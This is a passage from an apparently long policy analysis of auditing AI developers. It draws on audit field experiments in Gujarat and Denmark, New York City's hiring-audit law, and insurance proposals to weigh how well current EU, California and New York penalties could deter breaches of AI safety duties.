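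Whether any auditing is worthwhile in this model depends on how dangerous speed is. If skipping safety makes companies 1.5 times as fast, unaudited companies take risks that society would rather avoid when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, faster development is worth the risk in the model, so an effective audit does harm by slowing it. The thresholds are this high because a disaster in the basic version destroys only the company's own prize. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the technology's benefits, too much regulation becomes less of a danger and larger payments become worthwhile.

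Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, usually work even though they resemble adversarial incentives. Bova and colleagues point out that companies run these programmes themselves and aren't punished for the flaws they uncover. If a regulator began fining companies over bounty reports, the companies would have a reason to change their behaviour in response to bounty hunters.

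### An experiment with auditors' pay in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide a field test of what happens when auditors' incentives change. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably reported measurements they hadn't taken.

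In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

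Among the factories that kept the old system, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limit, compared with 56% in the back-checks. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new one. This suggests the change came from the incentives and not from choosing more honest auditors.

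About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system than in the comparison group. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group increased the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

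However, more accurate audits did not bring many more factories into compliance. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The pattern of penalties may explain why. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. More accurate audits therefore raised the expected penalty mostly for the worst polluters, and those were the factories that cut their emissions. A higher chance of detection does little to deter violations when the penalty is close to zero.

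The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts support one another. If auditors weren't randomly assigned to factories, for example, an auditor facing back-checks could still profit from a reputation for leniency. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth about $7,300.

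The back-check may be the hardest part to copy for AI audits. Two teams can sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare their results with a known legal limit. Repeating an audit of machine unlearning could take more than a thousand computing runs, and two competent teams might still disagree because their tests differ. Random assignment and central payment don't depend on an agreed test, so they would be easier to adopt.

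### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Most proposals for AI audits in 2025 and 2026 kept the old Gujarat arrangement, in that the developer would typically choose and pay its auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes plans for governments to set safety goals and license private "independent verification organisations", which would compete to certify developers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five of them, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court. California's SB 813, which would have offered certified developers protection from lawsuits, failed.

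The best argument for private verifiers is that they can keep up with AI. Legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules soon become outdated. Verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. But if developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers compete for developers' approval, and auditors in Gujarat did so by charging less than an honest audit costs. A licence that the government can withdraw is supposed to prevent this, but Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, and that had not been enough to keep audits honest.

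Brundage and colleagues favour private auditing and propose stronger safeguards for it. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop developers shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would hold them to account, as a US board does for the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

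AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for the harm has a reason to look for breaches, like the auditor in the inspection game, which loses 8 from a breach and recovers 5 by catching it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that insurers also want to lower risks so they can offer cheaper premiums and win customers. Car insurers already provide safety training and monitor how people drive. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Trout and Dattani have a stake in the argument, since both work for the AI Underwriting Company, according to the January 2026 report by Brundage and colleagues.

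This argument works only if the insurer bears enough of the harm. In the inspection game, an insurer liable for less than a fifth of the harm would save less than 1 by catching a breach, so an audit that costs 1 would never be worthwhile. Policies usually cap payouts, and the largest AI disasters could exceed any insurer's capital. Insurance can also weaken deterrence by covering losses the developer would otherwise bear, unless the premium rises when the developer takes more risk.

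To set such a premium, the insurer has to know what the developer is doing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' security. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a *Financial Times* report that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes. Requiring developers to buy insurance therefore doesn't ensure that anyone will sell it at a price that reflects the quality of the developers' safeguards.

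Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure the disasters that private companies can't cover. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join and pay premiums based on their risk. This would give the government a financial reason to inspect, although Trout acknowledges that it would not work for a catastrophe too large for any government to cover.

The case for government auditors is strongest where a mistake could harm many outsiders and the evidence is secret. Fortune (2026) notes that Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem may fly, whereas AI companies build their models and decide what counts as passing a safety test. Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries and found that public bodies tended to do more of it where risks were severe or uncertain, verification was costly and the information was sensitive. They recommend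 that public bodies help run safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings, and that private firms do most other audits under public supervision. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Their comparison did not measure which division of work between public and private auditors catches more breaches.

A public evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract, and a legal duty to inspect means that nobody has to volunteer. Its motivation is less certain, since officials' pay rarely depends on what they find and a legislature can cut their budget. In the model of Bova and colleagues, a government regulator with the same detection rate as the private auditors deters all the unsafe development that society would want to prevent, but it also keeps slowing companies in cases where the model counts speed as worth the risk.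 Private auditors stop inspecting in those cases because they can't earn their payment. They lose this advantage over the regulator if the harm to outsiders is large, which is also when government evaluation is most useful.

The Gujarat reform suggests that governments can combine these options. A government could license private AI verifiers, assign them to developers at random, pay them from a levy on developers, and have its own evaluators repeat one audit in five. With only a handful of developers and perhaps five verifiers, the same verifiers and developers would meet often, so a verifier might still be lenient with a company that could later offer it other work. The government would therefore also need to ban verifiers from selling other services to the companies they audit.

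## Do audited firms respond as the models predict?

In nearly all of these models, a developer facing a given audit policy breaches less when it expects to lose more from a breach. Comparing firms that are inspected often with firms that are inspected rarely is a poor test of this, because inspectors tend to visit the firms they expect to break the rules. Factories that get ten visits a year may well pollute more than factories that get one, so a simple comparison would suggest that inspections cause pollution. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who faces extra checks.

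Experiments that randomly assign firms a fixed audit rate can show how firms react to a given threat, but not where firms and the auditor would end up if both could adjust, because the auditor can't respond. In the simultaneous inspection game, the auditor responds to a larger penalty by auditing less, and the breach rate stays the same.

### Audit letters in Denmark

The largest test of this kind concerns income tax. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the rest. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a one in two chance of being audited.

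The results depended on whether a third party had also reported the income. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the Danish tax authority. Evasion on this income was close to zero, and neither a past audit nor a letter changed what people declared. Evasion was substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported, and both the audits and the letters led people to declare significantly more of it. The letter that said an audit was certain had the larger effect.

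The deterrence condition can explain this pattern. Suppose someone hides income on which the tax is 100, and anyone the authority catches must pay the tax plus a fine of 100. Evasion pays only if the chance of detection is below one half. A computer that compares the tax return with the employer's figures will catch hidden wages almost every time, so the threat of an audit adds no deterrence. Hidden cash income can be detected only by an audit. If the authority normally audits 2% of people and an audit finds such income 80% of the time, the chance of detection is 1.6%. A letter that promises a 50% chance of an audit raises it to 40%, still too low to deter someone who cares only about money. A guaranteed audit raises it to 80%, which is enough.

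The larger effect of the letter that said an audit was certain is better evidence for the model than the effect of letters in general. A letter could also work by reminding people of their duty or making them feel watched, but both letters did that.

The letters made the authority the leader in a Stackelberg game, since it announced an audit rate before people filed their returns. Taxpayers seem to have believed the announcement, presumably because the authority has the legal power to audit anyone. An AI auditor that needs the developer's permission could not make the same threat.

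The simplest models explain the effect of past audits less well. In a one-off game with a known audit rate, last year's audit should not affect this year's return. The audited taxpayers may have concluded that the authority was watching them, or learned what an audit can find. Harrington's model, in which a caught offender faces more frequent inspections, comes closer to describing this than a game with a fixed audit rate.

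The experiment varied the chance of an audit but not the size of the fine. It therefore supports one part of the deterrence condition but does not test Tsebelis's argument about penalties.

Most claims that AI developers make resemble self-reported income. No third party sends a regulator a separate record of how much noise a company used in training. The Danish results suggest that audits matter most for claims like these, and that an independent record can replace many audits. A regulator could use a cloud provider's logs to confirm how much computing power a training run used, but not to determine the privacy budget.

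### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

Extra inspections had a much smaller effect in India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat on a sample of 960 factories. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance in that group rose only slightly.

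This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Doubling the audit rate should double the expected penalty, but the penalty varied widely between factories. The earlier Gujarat experiment had found that the regulator was at least seven times as likely to take costly action against an extreme polluter as against a mild one. Because the extra visits were random, most went to factories that had little to fear from them.

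Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator chose which factories to inspect. In their model, the regulator receives a rough signal of each factory's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. Using data from the experiment, they estimated that half of the factories could expect less than one inspection a year, while the factories that seemed dirtiest could expect as many as ten. Inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

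The regulator's information was still poor. The two findings are compatible because even a weak signal helps when serious offenders are rare. Suppose one factory in ten is an extreme polluter and only those factories respond to a visit. Random inspections would reach one on a tenth of visits. A regulator that did three times as well would still choose the wrong factory on seven visits in ten. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

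The threefold advantage is a simulation result, so it depends on the model of how the regulator and the factories behave. The experiment shows only that the random visits did little and found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own visits did. However, Kang and Silveira also found evidence that discretion helps when they studied water pollution in California. They estimated that if regulators could no longer adjust punishments to each polluter's characteristics, enforcement would cost more and the polluters whose violations do the most harm would comply less. They also found that regulators punished similar violations differently mainly because compliance cost some polluters more than others, rather than because some regulators were stricter.

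The Gujarat results support models in which the auditor concentrates on certain targets, such as the audit games of Blocki and colleagues, where the best policy may leave some claims unchecked. They are also evidence against applying the two-by-two game too literally. Its single audit rate makes sense when all developers look alike to the auditor, but otherwise it wastes most of the inspections.

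Discretion can conflict with commitment, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a regulator that picks its own targets is following the evidence or doing favours. A published rule that ties the inspection rate to observable warning signs would keep much of the benefit of both. The earlier Gujarat experiment restricted a different kind of discretion, the auditors' freedom to report whatever suited their clients.

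### Why did so few New York employers publish audits?

New York City's Local Law 144 provides evidence on an audit requirement for AI itself. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares outcomes across sexes and racial groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio, which is their selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer breaches it by failing to audit, publish or notify, regardless of what an audit would have found.

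Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for well over a year, until November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published a report. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

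Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so the low numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) reports that this strict definition allowed most employers to conclude that the law didn't cover them.

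The compliance rate could therefore be almost anything:

| Employers in the sample with a covered tool | Share of them that published an audit |
|---|---|
| 391 (all) | 4.6% |
| 98 (a quarter) | 18% |
| 18 | 100% |

*Null Compliance* takes its title from the problem that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell an employer in breach from one that has nothing to audit. Employers may also have been waiting for an auditor, sent their notices by email, or put the report where nobody would find it. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes some that responded to the law by avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. A count of published audits does not include those employers.

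Better evidence of breaches came in December 2025, when the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the city had missed; the city had found one. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city struggled most when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate.

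If each of the 17 cases involved a different company, more than half of the 32 companies may have broken the law. The breaches were only possible ones, and the companies may not be typical, so the figure can't be applied to the whole city. But it makes legal discretion hard to believe as the explanation for all the silence. Many employers were probably not covered by the law, or had arranged not to be, and a substantial share of the rest probably did not comply.

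The deterrence condition suggests why employers might not comply. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts all year could cost at most $547,500. If the city finds about 6% of the breaches it reviews, as the state audit implies, the expected fine is roughly $30,000 a year, even for an employer that is certain to be reviewed and would get the highest fine if caught. Most employers ran a much smaller risk because the city acted on complaints, and *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints as of its publication. Job seekers rarely know that a tool has screened them or whether the law covers it, and they have no personal reward for complaining because they can't sue under the law themselves.

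Compliance could also cost an employer far more than the price of an audit, because publishing evidence of discrimination invites a lawsuit or a federal investigation. Either could cost much more than the city's fine, and no federal agency had promised to protect employers that published their results. Employers that expect bad results have the most to lose from an audit, since good results are safe to publish.

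The published audits are consistent with this behavior. Gerchick and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 13 reports in which 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results may also have not published them, and a fifth of the ratios had missing information. Gerchick and colleagues also show that many tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for applicants whose sex or race is unknown. We therefore can't tell from the published results whether the law has reduced discrimination.

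New York's experience doesn't fit the models' assumption that the developer's claim, or the rule it must follow, is fixed before the game begins. An employer under Local Law 144 can comply, breach the law, or arrange its hiring so that the law doesn't apply. If compliance costs an employer $50,000, including the risk of lawsuits, and staying outside the law costs $20,000 in extra staff time, the employer saves $30,000 by staying outside the law instead of complying.

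| Expected fine for a breach | What the employer does |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | breaches |
| $30,000 | stays outside the law |
| $500,000 | stays outside the law |

A larger fine ends the breach but never produces an audit. Lawmakers may be content if employers leave the law's scope by having people make more of the decisions. If employers only describe the same process differently, the fine has achieved nothing. To get more audits, the city would have to make it harder for employers to leave the law's scope or make it less risky for them to publish honestly.

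### How much could current AI penalties deter?

Three laws set penalties for the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and the European Union's are the largest. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began in August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can also fine a company that refuses access.

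California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The law gives no agency a routine right to inspect models and does not require an outside audit, so the state must rely largely on company reports, whistleblowers and its ordinary investigative powers.

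New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties, with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general will enforce it, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum penalties ten times as high.

If an audit is certain, the condition a × d × P ≥ G reduces to d × P ≥ G, so the largest gain that a fine can deter is the fine multiplied by the detection probability.

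| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred at 10% detection | Largest gain deterred at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act, turnover up to €500 million | €15 million | €1.5 million | €7.5 million |
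| EU AI Act, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | €60 million | €300 million |

If auditors check only half of developers, every gain in the table halves.

The American figures are small for companies of this size. Even the smallest developer classed as large under SB 53 takes in $100,000 of revenue in less than two hours. The European fine rises with turnover, so it can deter a gain of up to 0.3% of annual turnover if the chance of detection is 10%, and up to 1.5% if the chance is 50%.

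A developer might gain 20 million, in dollars or euros, by skipping a safety test it has promised and releasing its product earlier. To deter this, the fine must be 200 million if the chance of detection is 10%, or 40 million if it is 50%. The maximum European fine reaches €200 million for companies with a turnover of about €6.7 billion, and €40 million for those with about €1.3 billion. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to prove 200 separate violations to reach the higher fine and 40 to reach the lower one. One skipped test might involve several violations, such as a breach of the developer's framework and a false statement about it, but hardly 40.

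Recovering the gain would help much only if detection is fairly likely. If a developer that is caught must give up its gain as well as pay the fine, the threat deters violations worth up to d × P / (1 − d) to the developer. For a $1 million fine, that limit is $1 million at 50% detection, twice the figure in the table, but only about $111,000 at 10%.

All these figures use the maximum fine, but regulators may impose far less, as European data protection authorities often do. The Commission must consider how serious a breach is, how long it lasted and whether the fine is proportionate.

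SB 53 also lets developers write much of the standard that the state then holds them to. A company must follow its own safety framework, so one that worries about a fine can promise less. It must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, which makes weakened commitments visible but doesn't prevent them. As with the employers in New York, a stronger threat could lead to weaker commitments instead of better performance.

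### Losses beyond the fine

A developer caught in a breach may also lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw its product. If these losses add up to L, the threat can deter any gain up to d × (P + L). Suppose exposure would cost a company with a turnover of €20 billion 1% of its business for a year, or €200 million. This raises the largest gain the threat can deter by €20 million if the chance of detection is 10%, and by €100 million if it is 50%. Unlike the American fines, these losses grow with the company, so they could easily make up nearly all of the threat for a large developer in California.

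In Europe, the Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market. For a company that depends on one leading model, this could be worse than the largest fine.

Some of these losses can occur without an auditor, because a journalist, a rival or an employee can expose a breach. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and this protection may raise the probability of detection more than a larger fine would raise the penalty.

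However, customers can react only to what they learn. Brundage and colleagues warn that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether an assessment's negative findings were softened or withheld. A developer that controls what an auditor publishes can therefore reduce L even when the audit finds the breach. Brundage and colleagues add that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its system. Customers may also care little about a breach that harms other people, such as a missing safeguard against cyberattacks.

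Lawsuits can discourage a developer from checking its own system. *Null Compliance* describes how organisations that fear legal risk may choose to remain ignorant. Suppose a test of a released product has a one-in-five chance of producing evidence that would cost the developer $50 million in court, and that no plaintiff could win without that evidence. The expected legal cost of running the test is then $10 million, ten times California's maximum fine for breaking a promise to run it.
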